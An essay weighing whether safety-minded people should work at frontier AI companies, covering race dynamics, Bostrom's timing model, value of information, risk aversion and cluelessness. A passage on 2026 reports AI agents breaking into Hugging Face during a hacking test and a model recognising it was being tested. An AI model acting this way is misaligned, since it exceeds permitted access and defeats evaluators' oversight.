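Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 to put safety first. They believe leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as writing about them. According to 80,000 Hours, a careful company at the front could share safety methods, warn others about dangers it finds in its own systems, lobby for good laws, and set standards that rivals copy. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in 2023, which set out safety measures for increasingly capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic influenced them.

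An AI company's impact depends on how likely it is to lead and how closely others follow it. Whether that impact is good depends on how much safer the company is than the one that would otherwise lead, and on how much it adds to the race.

Suppose AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if an ordinary company led. A more careful founder has a 50 percent chance of taking the lead, which would cut the risk to 10 percent. Founding the company would then reduce the overall risk by 5 percentage points. But if the extra competition also hurries every company and adds 3 points to the risk whoever leads, the net reduction is only 2 points. If it adds 6 points, founding the company does harm. A founder who misjudges only this effect could therefore be wrong about whether the company does good or harm.

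A commenter on the LessWrong debate argued that if safety-minded people refuse to help the most careful company, a less careful one may win, and thought that both sides had neglected this point. The commenter compared AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Ben replied that people should help with a project that might cause human extinction only if they have a worked-out plan for preventing extinction, and that a team still looking for such a plan doesn't meet this condition.

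The atomic bomb also shows how uncertain the comparison with a rival can be. As the commenter acknowledged, Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, but the scientists couldn't have known that. An engineer who joins a company to beat a more reckless rival needs to estimate how close the rival is. As Ellen observed, each company can use the same reasoning about the others, and then all of them go faster.

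### When faster AI might be good

People who argue against these jobs usually start from the fact that they speed up AI. The harm from that depends on how much time an employee's work takes away from others who are trying to reduce the risks. But speeding up AI is harmful only if it is worse for AI to arrive earlier, which some people who work on capabilities don't believe.

Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about how separate safety and capability are. Researchers could solve safety without working on capability if the two problems were separate. If they were nearly the same problem, safety would require capability work, and condemning that work would leave it to people who didn't care about safety. The commenter suspected the truth was somewhere in between.

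Others think capability work has gone from harmful to beneficial because alignment is turning out to be easier than they feared. Some have argued, for example, that AI models tend to form concepts similar to human ones, which would make the models easier to understand and direct. But easy alignment only reduces the harm of going faster. For capability work to be beneficial, waiting must also have some downside.

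Suppose delaying AI by a year would remove a tenth of the risk from AI but add a 0.2 percent chance of a nuclear war or pandemic that safe AI would have prevented. If the risk from AI is 30 percent, the delay removes 3 percentage points of risk and adds about 0.2. If the risk is only 1 percent, the delay removes just 0.1 points, so it does harm. On these assumptions, faster AI is better whenever the risk is below 2 percent. Two engineers who disagree only about how hard alignment is could therefore disagree about whether the same job does good. But capability research is so crowded that even an optimist has little reason to think one more engineer would help much.

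Whether taking the job does good or harm can also depend on your values. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the point of view of people alive now. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it goes well. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

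His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. With superintelligent medicine, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, developing it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

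This model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 40 years left on average and a constant death rate. About 2.5 percent of them die each year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5 percent of its current value. Suppose also that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth every year. The chance of a safe launch goes from 80 to 84 percent in the first year, an increase of 5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile. In the fourth year the increase is only 2.3 percent, so the best time to launch is after three years.

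In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best delay is a few years at most, and often zero. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch. He tends to favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Someone who took a job for this reason would also have to believe that the company would pause at that point, even with rivals close behind.

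Bostrom leaves out the interests of people who don't yet exist. Suppose delaying superintelligence by a year reduces the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, and that superintelligence would prevent all the deaths that now occur. About 170,000 people die every day, so around 62 million would die during the delay. The lower risk would save an expected 40 million of the 8 billion people alive today, so the delay does more harm than good if only people alive today count. If preventing extinction also allowed another 100 billion people to live, and their lives counted equally, the delay would save an expected 500 million more and do far more good than harm.

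Bostrom says in the paper's online version that other factors also affect the best timing overall, so he isn't recommending that we accept the 97 percent risk. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Readers who care about future generations, or who wouldn't gamble everyone's life for a longer average lifespan, can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still turn down the job.

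### What the companies did in 2026

If safety-minded employees and cautious companies have as much influence as their supporters claim, that influence should be visible when safety would put a company at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause development unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. 80,000 Hours gives Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as its example of a standard that others copied.

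OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had already allowed for a similar retreat. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that it lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Under such a rule, the least careful company can lead the others to lower their standards.

Both companies also accepted delays. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped more of its training, then shelved a model it had planned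 to release in October, Reuters reported.

The delays were limited. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether its Astra model was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had also released a newer version by late November.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and for international cooperation. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This is the best recent example of one leading company following another. But Altman was promising to accept outside scrutiny, which is a much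 smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and he had his own reasons to do so after the summer's incidents.

It is unclear whether employees caused the change of mood. The title of a letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, closely resembles that of Amodei's essay, but this doesn't show who persuaded whom. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz attributes the new willingness to speak up to the Hugging Face attack, the departure of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and the events around them. The attack could have alarmed staff and their managers at the same time, and any influence Coxon had came from leaving.

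Nobody can observe how OpenAI would respond to the same attack without safety-minded employees, or what the AI industry would be like without Anthropic. Suppose a pause after such an attack would be 90 percent likely if the staff had real influence, and still 60 percent likely if they had none, since a company also fears lawsuits and further break-ins. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be only 60 percent confident, after seeing a pause, that the staff had real influence.

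The disappointing decisions are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic might have dropped its pledge sooner, or dropped more of its policy, without the people who opposed the change. But the pledge might never have been at risk if Anthropic hadn't added to the competition. We can observe only one history of the industry, and both supporters and critics of these jobs can explain it.

In the clearest example of pressure changing a company's position, the pressure came mostly from outside. Wiblin describes how Anthropic promoted a draft federal law under which only the US Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft also restricted what individual states could do. Wiblin understood why Anthropic didn't want to give a hostile administration wide powers, but thought the draft would make it very hard to stop a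 reckless company. Because Anthropic had promoted it privately, most people had no chance to object until the text leaked. After fierce public criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part about the states. When Wiblin wrote, it still wasn't offering to let states halt training on their own.

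## Choosing by expected value when an action could help or harm

Someone with a job offer from an AI company may be unsure whether taking it would do good, and a donor may be unsure about funding a new kind of campaign. Suppose they can at least put probabilities on the possible effects. Leverage increases both the good and bad effects, so it doesn't determine whether they should go ahead, but it does affect how much effort they should put into finding out whether the action would do good.

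### Finding out first

A donor is considering a campaign that could do a lot of good or a lot of harm. Her estimate of its value, compared with doing nothing, follows a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 10. If she funds the campaign on this estimate alone, she should expect to do 2 units of harm, so she should not fund it.

Now suppose a study could tell her the campaign's true value before she decides. She would go ahead only if it was positive, which has a probability of about 42 percent. In those cases the campaign is worth 7.3 units on average, and in all the others she does nothing and loses nothing. Learning first is therefore worth about 3.1 units (42 percent of 7.3). For a mean of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, the general formula is

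value of learning first = *μ* × Φ(*μ*/*σ*) + *σ* × φ(*μ*/*σ*)

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of its bell curve at *z*. Here *μ*/*σ* is −0.2, so the formula gives −2 × 0.421 + 10 × 0.391, or 3.07.

If the campaign had a hundred times as much leverage, both *μ* and *σ* would be a hundred times larger. Funding it blindly would then do 200 units of harm, and learning first would be worth 307. A study that cost the equivalent of 5 units would be well worth funding for the large campaign but not for the small one. So high leverage can justify an investigation even when it makes acting without one much worse.

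The gain depends on substantial uncertainty about whether the campaign does good or harm. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 10, the campaign would have only about a 2 percent chance of doing good, and learning its true value would be worth less than 0.01 units. A study is worthless if nobody would act on its results, as when an organisation has already decided to go ahead regardless.

Real studies are imperfect. Suppose the donor's estimate after the study has some correlation with the true value, and she funds the campaign only if this new estimate is positive. To calculate what the study is worth, we replace *σ* in the formula with *σ* times the correlation:

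| Correlation between the new estimate and the truth | Value of learning first |
|---|---|
| 1 (a perfect study) | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 |

The value falls faster than the correlation does, because a weak study seldom gives her enough reason to change her mind. She also has to allow for the study's errors. If their standard deviation is 10, as large as her original uncertainty, she should move her estimate only halfway to the study's figure. A result of +1 then leaves her estimate at −0.5, and she should fund the campaign only if the result is above +2.

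Slow research is worth less too. If the study takes so long that 40 percent of the campaign's possible effects are lost, good and bad alike, even a perfect study is worth only 1.8 units, though that is still better than acting without a study or giving up. A donor whose estimate had a mean of +2, however, could act at once and expect to gain 2 units, or wait for a perfect study and expect 5.1 before allowing for delay. For her, waiting is a mistake if it would lose more than about 60 percent of the effect.

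This assumes that the research itself does no harm. Research into what AI systems can do may also help people build more capable ones, and in that case the donor also needs to estimate whether the research does more good than harm. A study completed next year also cannot measure effects that take decades to appear.

### Actions that people can undo

Sometimes the only way to learn what an action does is to try it, which is much less dangerous if people can stop. Suppose the campaign's effects would be spread evenly over ten years, and the first year would reveal its true value. A one-year trial does an expected 0.2 units of harm. If the donor then continues only if the campaign is doing good, the remaining nine years are worth nine tenths of 3.07 units. This plan is worth about 2.6 units in total, whereas committing to all ten years from the start would be worth −2.

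The difference comes from option value, the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more. Option value shrinks if stopping itself loses value. If undoing the campaign after the trial year would lose 3 units, the plan is worth about 1.0, and if it would lose 10, the plan is worth −1.1. Thomas Austin's rabbits are an extreme case, because by the time Australians could see the damage, nobody could remove the rabbits.

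An action may be reversible in principle but not in practice. An employee can resign from an AI company, but she is unlikely to if leaving would mean giving up a lot of money. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. A government that waits for better evidence before regulating an industry may find that the industry has become too powerful to regulate. Someone comparing two choices should therefore ask what each would prevent her from doing later.

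### When someone else holds the option

Rob Wiblin suggested that AI policy campaigners could preserve option value. Nobody knows whether an AI takeover or a seizure of power by people is the bigger threat, so they could prepare policies for both and let governments choose later. Holden Karnofsky replied, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, that option value is "kind of a bad concept" in policy. A company or charity that keeps its options open will make the later choice itself, but people who give a government a new power don't know who will be in office when it is used, or whether those officials will share their aims.

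The donor's example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that using a new power would have a value with the same distribution as her campaign, and that the government will know the true value when it decides:

| How the government uses the power | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Only when it does good | +3.1 |
| At random, half the time | −1.0 |
| Always | −2.0 |
| Only when it does harm | −5.1 |

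The formula for the value of learning before acting assumes the best of these cases. If the only alternative is the worst one, creating the power makes sense only if the chance of good use exceeds about 62 percent. Giving a government better information doesn't necessarily help, since one with bad aims would use it to do more harm.

Karnofsky applies this worry widely. He thinks almost anything that touches AI policy will either concentrate power or spread it out, and so has nearly a 50 percent chance of doing harm. He includes alignment research, because its findings will influence what governments do.

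His objection is strongest against broad powers that last indefinitely. People who draft a law can limit what officials may do with it, require a court's approval or add an expiry date, like the 45-day one in the draft law that Anthropic promoted. But a limit that stops a bad government from misusing a power may also stop a good one from using it for long enough. If a government would seize a much broader power in an emergency without the new law, a carefully limited one could be an improvement even in the hands of people nobody trusts.

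### Averse to which risk?

To someone who maximises expected value, an even chance of saving ten lives or none is worth as much as saving five for certain. A risk-averse person prefers the certain five. Some people who call themselves cautious dislike the risk that the world will turn out badly, while others dislike the risk that their own action will make it worse.

Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI will be dangerous. A law that slows AI down would prevent some of the damage if it is, but would only delay the benefits if AI is safe. The figures show how good the world would be on a scale from 0 to 100:

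| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 0 | 100 |
| With the law | 30 | 72 |
| Difference the law makes | +30 | −28 |

The law raises the average outcome from 50 to 51, so someone who maximises expected value slightly favours it. Someone averse to bad outcomes for the world supports it more firmly, because it also makes the worst outcome much better. But the law also has a 50 percent chance of leaving the world 28 units worse off, which matters more to a campaigner who is averse to causing harm herself. If she counts each unit of harm she causes as two, the law's expected value for her is −13, and she opposes it.

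If the law's harm in the safe case rose from 28 to 32, its expected value would be −1. Someone averse to bad outcomes for the world might still support it, for the same reason people insure their houses even though insurers pay out less than they collect.

### Caring about one's own difference

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that aversion to risk in one's own contribution conflicts with benevolence, defined as wanting the world to be better. In one example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give. He thinks a charity that distributes mosquito nets will probably do slightly more good than one that treats children for worms, but that each has a 50 percent chance of doing no good in the long run. He is tempted to split the money because that may reduce the chance that he achieves nothing to 25 percent. But his $1,000 makes almost no difference to the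 overall risks facing the world. Splitting it mainly protects him from having given in vain, and the expected benefit to other people is a little smaller.

A second example shows the conflict more exactly. A donor chooses what to do before someone tosses a fair coin, and the figures show how good the world will be afterwards:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
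| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about the world should choose B. But A improves on doing nothing by 10 however the coin lands, and B improves on it by either 0 or 21. A donor who is sufficiently averse to risk in the difference she makes will choose A. (If the value she places on a difference is its square root, she prefers A until B's better result reaches 40. A footnote in the paper implies a limit of 22.5, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

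Option B stochastically dominates option A, meaning that whatever standard we set, B is at least as likely as A to produce a world that meets it, and for some standards B is more likely to do so. Greaves and colleagues think a benevolent person must never choose a stochastically dominated option.

The principle of rejecting stochastically dominated options may rule out more than it appears to. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that if people are uncertain enough about everything else that affects the value of their options, many choices that maximise expected value also stochastically dominate the alternatives. A cautious person who doubts that she should always maximise expected value would then still have to do so in many ordinary cases. Tarsney hopes to reach this result without letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide everything. His argument relies on adding background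 uncertainty to each option, so it does not apply to someone who considers only her own contribution.

The same attitude can lead a group to a result that every member can see is worse. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but has a small harmful side effect, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects would succeed. Each prefers to be sure of achieving something, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four lives and caused no harm.

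Greaves and colleagues suggest that people like Mustafa may want their own lives to be meaningful, which is a different aim from improving the world. They don't conclude that wanting to make a difference is wrong, and it may be possible to repair the attitude. *Better difference-making views* proposes, among other changes, that people stop treating inaction as the default against which they measure every choice. It also proposes matching outcomes by rank, which means comparing an option's best result with the best result of doing nothing, and its worst with the worst. In the coin example, A then improves each result by 10, while B improves one by 10 and the other by 11, so the donor chooses B.

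A more practical reason for reluctance to act is that the campaigner may suspect she is too optimistic about her own projects. She may then give extra weight to harm as a safety margin. But her doubt is about her probabilities, and if she has already lowered her estimate of the chance of success to allow for it, the extra weight counts the same doubt twice.

### Risk aversion and human extinction

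Aversion to bad outcomes for the world can also have startling results. Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are those that protect and improve the very long-term future. Longtermists usually favour preventing extinction, because they expect the future to be good on average. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) asks what happens if they keep their view of what is good but become averse to risk.

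He uses a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. In his example, a birdwatcher can visit a reserve where she will see 49 new species for certain, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected number, 50. Under Buchak's theory, she may apply a function that reduces the 50 percent chance, such as raising it to the power of 1.5, which gives about 0.35. The second reserve is then worth only about 35 species to her, so she chooses the first.

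Pettigrew imagines four possible futures:

- humanity lives very happily for a billion years (probability 1 in 100,000)
- it has a mediocre long future or a happy shorter one (nearly 99 percent)
- it becomes extinct within a century (1 percent)
- it lives in misery for a billion years (1 in 10 million)

He assumes that the long miserable future would be as bad as the long happy one would be good. One imaginary charity lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Another, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. Both change the chances of the other three futures in proportion.

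Preventing extinction has a far higher expected value, since it adds a hundred times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. But the birdwatcher's function reduces the happy future's weight from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, because that future is the best outcome and is unlikely. It raises the miserable future's weight from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the charity that hastens extinction ranks higher.

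A donor averse to her own action making things worse would reject that charity, because on Pettigrew's figures her gift would be a hundred times as likely to prevent the happy future as the miserable one. She might not support the other charity either, because her gift would almost certainly achieve nothing, and Greaves and colleagues describe people who choose global health for this reason. So with the same probabilities, a donor could favor hastening extinction out of one kind of caution, buying mosquito nets out of another, or preventing extinction if she maximizes expected value.

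Pettigrew thinks the argument may apply even to people who are not averse to risk. He describes eight roped climbers whose leader must decide whether to go on when a fall would injure everyone. Three of them would rather turn back, and he thinks she should turn back even though the other five would take the risk. If people who choose for others should give extra weight to the preferences of the cautious, and most people are cautious, then anyone choosing on behalf of humanity should be cautious too.

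He stays neutral about what the argument shows. Many readers will take its conclusion as proof that something is wrong with the premises, and he doesn't say they are mistaken.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. They argue that the leader should turn back because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. That explains why a doctor may offer a risky but promising operation to a patient who agrees to it, even if the doctor knows nothing about the patient's attitude to risk.

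They also reply that the conclusion doesn't follow even for very cautious people. Someone who fears a long miserable future could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious one is, reducing the chance of that future by a given amount is better if it makes good futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. Trying to hasten extinction could also increase the danger of lasting misery, because humanity could end peacefully only if nearly everyone cooperated, which won't happen.

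This reply is convincing as practical advice, but it doesn't refute Pettigrew's theoretical point, because his ranking of the two charities still holds if they are the only choices. Extinction is also irreversible. A generation that keeps humanity going can look for better ways to prevent misery, although, as with Karnofsky's governments, it can't choose who will use that opportunity.

### One act or a shared policy

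So far each person has judged her own action and taken other people's behaviour as given. She could instead ask what would happen if everyone in her position did the same. Conjecture applies this test to safety researchers whose work speeds up AI a little. It objects that these small accelerations add up, and it calls reasoning that ignores this "dangerous decision theory".

The accelerations from many researchers would add up, but so would the benefits. Suppose 1,000 researchers each lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.0005 percentage points, but also bring dangerous AI 0.01 weeks closer. If each lost week adds 0.02 points to the risk, each researcher adds back 0.0002 points, for a net reduction of 0.0003. Together they lose ten weeks but still reduce the risk by 0.3 points. When both effects grow in proportion to the number of people, the group's net effect is good if each person's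 is good, and harmful if each person's is harmful.

Conjecture's test is more useful for catching small losses that get rounded down to zero. Suppose each researcher's work loses 0.04 weeks, or just under seven hours. That adds 0.0008 points of risk, more than the 0.0005 she removes. If she assumes a few hours can't matter and counts the loss as zero, she will think her work is beneficial. All 1,000 researchers can make this mistake, together losing 40 weeks and raising the risk by a net 0.3 points. Thinking about the whole group makes the mistake easier to see, though she could also avoid it by counting her own few hours properly.

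The sign can also change if the effects are not proportional. If many of the researchers who each lose 0.01 weeks duplicate one another's work, they might together remove only 0.15 points of risk instead of 0.5. The ten lost weeks would still add 0.2 points, so the group would do harm, although any one of them working alone would have done good. The reverse can happen if the first few publications reveal everything that helps capability research. Later ones then lose no more time, and the group might do good even if its first member did harm.

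Someone who knows what the others are doing can account for most of this. If a hundred people have already covered her topic, she should expect to add less safety than the first person did. Conjecture's objection is therefore a good warning against leaving things out of the calculation, but it doesn't by itself show that a small acceleration is never worth accepting.

### When similar people choose alike

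A group can still do harm when each member calculates her own effect correctly. Suppose that each of the 1,000 researchers could publish a result that removes 0.0005 points of risk. But if more than 100 of them publish, the results together will start a new race between companies and add 1 point. If everyone publishes, they remove 0.5 points and add 1, so risk rises by 0.5 points.

A researcher who expects all the others to publish can't prevent the race by holding back. She would only deprive the world of her result, so she publishes. The others reason the same way, and each is right about the effect of her own choice.

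Greaves and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem. Malin and Jill want to have lunch together, and both prefer curry to pizza. Each expects the other to go to the pizza restaurant, so they go there. Their aims are good and their beliefs are true, but they end up with the worse lunch. A phone call would solve the problem, and researchers could likewise agree on what to publish. The researchers would need a way to enforce the agreement only if their aims differed.

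If the researchers can't communicate, the answer may depend on one's theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected consequences, counting only what the act itself would cause. Her choice doesn't affect what the other researchers do, so if she expects them to publish, on this theory she should publish too.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. If the other researchers have similar training and face the same arguments, her decision to hold back is some evidence that they will hold back too. Suppose that with probability *r* they will all choose as she does, and that otherwise they will all publish. She should then expect the risk to rise by 0.5 points if she publishes and by about 0.5 × (1 − *r*) points if she holds back. Holding back is better once *r* is above roughly 0.1 percent, because one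 result matters so little compared with the race. Some other theories reach a similar answer by treating her choice as the output of a way of reasoning that many people share.

Critics of evidential decision theory object that her restraint gives her good news about the others' choices but doesn't change those choices. If the others have already sent off their papers, her restraint can't recall them. Defenders reply that people who reason as she does will get a better result than people who follow causal decision theory, and that a better result is what she wanted. Philosophers have not settled the dispute.

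The shared test may matter less in practice than it seems to. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he accepts it for problems like littering, where things go better if people who think alike act alike, but denies that it counts against his job at Anthropic. He argues that many AI developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so their choices correlate little with his. If Anthropic dropped out, he thinks they would be delighted by the better chance of winning. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and the overall effect would be bad.

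The publication example shows when this reply works. If 400 of the 1,000 researchers will publish whatever happens, there will be a race even if the other 600 all hold back. Their restraint would lose 0.3 points of safety without preventing the race, so they should publish under both theories. If only 50 are certain to publish, the other 950 could prevent the race together, and the right choice can depend on the theory.

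So Karnofsky's conclusion depends on how many developers would slow down if others did. He gave the interview in July 2025, and his wife's shares gave him a financial interest in the answer. Sam Altman's later promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators suggests that at least one major rival may respond to what Anthropic does. But a public promise influences rivals causally, so supporters of causal decision theory can count that influence too.

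## Choosing when the direction of the effect cannot be estimated

To calculate an expected value, a donor needs a probability for each possible effect. Sometimes she has no probabilities she could defend, and every new argument she hears changes her mind about whether her campaign would do good.

### Arguments that keep reversing the answer

A crucial consideration is a fact or argument that, once taken into account, overturns a conclusion about what to do. In the lecture *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) uses the analogy of a hiker who has been working out her exact bearing and how much water she can pour away. She then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes all her careful readings useless.

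Bostrom's main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule. Some of the reasoning comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Each step reverses the one before:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because it could also produce new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it sooner or later, and irresponsible people would make it more dangerous.
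4. Don't fund it, because responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would leave them less time to prepare for the dangers.
5. Fund it, because nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer to finish.
6. Oppose funding, because superintelligence or surveillance of everyone could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not remove the dangers from them, so it should come last.
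7. Don't oppose funding, because scientists would resent it and stop cooperating on safeguards, where a small group could achieve more.

Steps 4 and 5 rest on different assumptions about when people start to prepare. Suppose a nanotechnology project that starts now would take 15 years, and one that starts in ten years would take 8, because other technology will have advanced by then. Starting now brings nanotechnology forward from year 18 to year 15. If people prepare only while a project is running, starting now still gives them 15 years to prepare instead of 8. If they would prepare anyway, starting now gives them three years less.

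There is no reason to think step 7 is the last. Suppose a donor's latest argument implies that an action is worth +10, but an argument she hasn't discovered has a 40 percent chance of turning this into −10. The action's expected value is then only +2. With two such arguments, each with a 40 percent chance of reversing the result, it is +0.4. Bostrom therefore advises people to change their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require.

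Bostrom thinks these reversals are most common for people who try to improve the whole future. Billions of people have tried to live well and seen the results, but nobody has practice at improving the next billion years. Even a trivial improvement is hard to judge on that scale. A secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer scientists saves them time, but the main effect may be to speed up AI, and Bostrom thinks she may have made the world worse in expectation.

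He suggests working out what we want more or less of before asking where we have leverage. In 2014 he tentatively wanted slower progress in AI and computer hardware, faster progress in controlling AI, and more international cooperation. He couldn't say whether faster economic growth would be good. He was also unsure about preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes, since a minor disaster might teach people how to avoid a much larger one.

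Bostrom offers several partial remedies:

- Avoid hasty actions, especially irreversible ones.
- Pay for more analysis, to find the considerations that are still missing.
- Give each moral theory a say in proportion to how likely it is to be true, as if the theories had sent delegates to a parliament.
- Put more weight on near-term aims while the distant ones remain unclear.
- Improve society's ability to use its powers wisely, which matters more here than adding to those powers.

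He doesn't claim that any of these solves the problem. More analysis, for instance, may produce an eighth and ninth step without reaching the end.

### When unknown effects cancel out

Cluelessness means being unable to tell from the evidence whether an action's total effects are good or bad. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds in 2016.

Someone who helps a pedestrian across a road delays a few drivers by several seconds. Because of the delay, one of the drivers may conceive a different child that night, and that child might grow up to be a tyrant. But the delay could just as easily prevent a tyrant's birth. The helper has no reason to expect one result more than the other, so he can assume that these effects cancel in expectation and decide based on the benefit he can see. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness.

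In complex cluelessness, a person has specific reasons to think an action does good, specific reasons to think it does harm, and no clear way to weigh them. Mosquito nets save children's lives, but they may also change how many people are born, and a larger population could strengthen a poor country's economy or strain its water and farmland. A donor has some evidence for each effect, but she can't assume they cancel, because they have different causes and could differ enormously in size.

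Longtermists want to make it more likely that humanity survives and is happy, but in *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), Pettigrew worries that their work also makes it more likely that humanity survives and is miserable. For example, virologists sometimes create dangerous viruses to learn how to defend against them, but a virus could escape or someone could use it as a threat. Similarly, researchers who imagine terrible uses of AI to prevent them might write a blueprint for anyone who wants to carry them out.

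Pettigrew imagines a £100 donation that raises the chance of a trillion happy lives by 0.0002 percentage points and the chance of a trillion miserable ones by 0.0001. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, the expected gain equals a million happy lives. If the chance of misery also rose by 0.0002 points, the gain would be zero, and the donor would do better to buy mosquito nets. If it rose by 0.0003 points, she would do as much harm as she had hoped to do good. Nobody can measure such tiny changes in probability, so she can't find out which of the three figures is right.

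### Using a range of probabilities

Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that most people already reject unlimited precision. If a friend told you the chance of rain tomorrow was 0.50496847, you would think she was being silly. Some philosophers therefore represent a belief by a set of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities. The set contains the admissible probabilities, meaning those the evidence doesn't rule out.

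Suppose a donor's evidence tells her only that a campaign has a 40 to 60 percent chance of helping. The campaign does 10 units of good if it helps and 10 units of harm if it doesn't. For a chance of helping *p*, its expected value is 20*p* − 10:

| Chance that the campaign helps | Expected value | Expected value with 100 times the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | −200 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +2 | +200 |

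The extra leverage makes the range a hundred times wider, but the range still includes both positive and negative values. Evidence about the chance of helping could determine the sign. If she learned that the chance was at least 55 percent, the campaign would be worth at least +1, or at least +100 with the greater leverage.

If she were sure that the chance was exactly 50 percent, the campaign would be exactly as good as doing nothing, and any small improvement would make it better. But if the chance could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, an improvement worth 1 unit only moves the range of the campaign's expected value to between −1 and +3. She still can't say whether the campaign is better than doing nothing, so the two options are incomparable.

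The donor could follow a rule called maximality, which permits any option unless another has a higher expected value on every admissible probability. It permits both the campaign and doing nothing. The rule can still rank some options whose ranges of expected value overlap, because it compares them at each probability separately. The improved campaign has an expected value 1 unit higher than the original at every probability, so she shouldn't choose the original when the improved one is available.

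Oddly, maximality can permit an action because it has more leverage, even if it is no more likely to help. Suppose she could instead pay for a programme that is certain to do 3 units of good. The campaign is worth at most +2, so the rule forbids it. With a hundred times the leverage, the campaign could be worth +200, so the rule permits it, even though it could also be worth −200.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

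DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this kind of reasoning to impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. He concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. He thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people who have no idea how their actions will affect the universe.

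*Cluelessness*, his 2026 summary of the argument, divides it into three premises. First, preferring an action on impartial grounds requires a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. Second, nobody has such a reason if their picture of the consequences is so vague that the answer depends on how they fill in the details. Third, everyone's picture of an action's total consequences is that vague.

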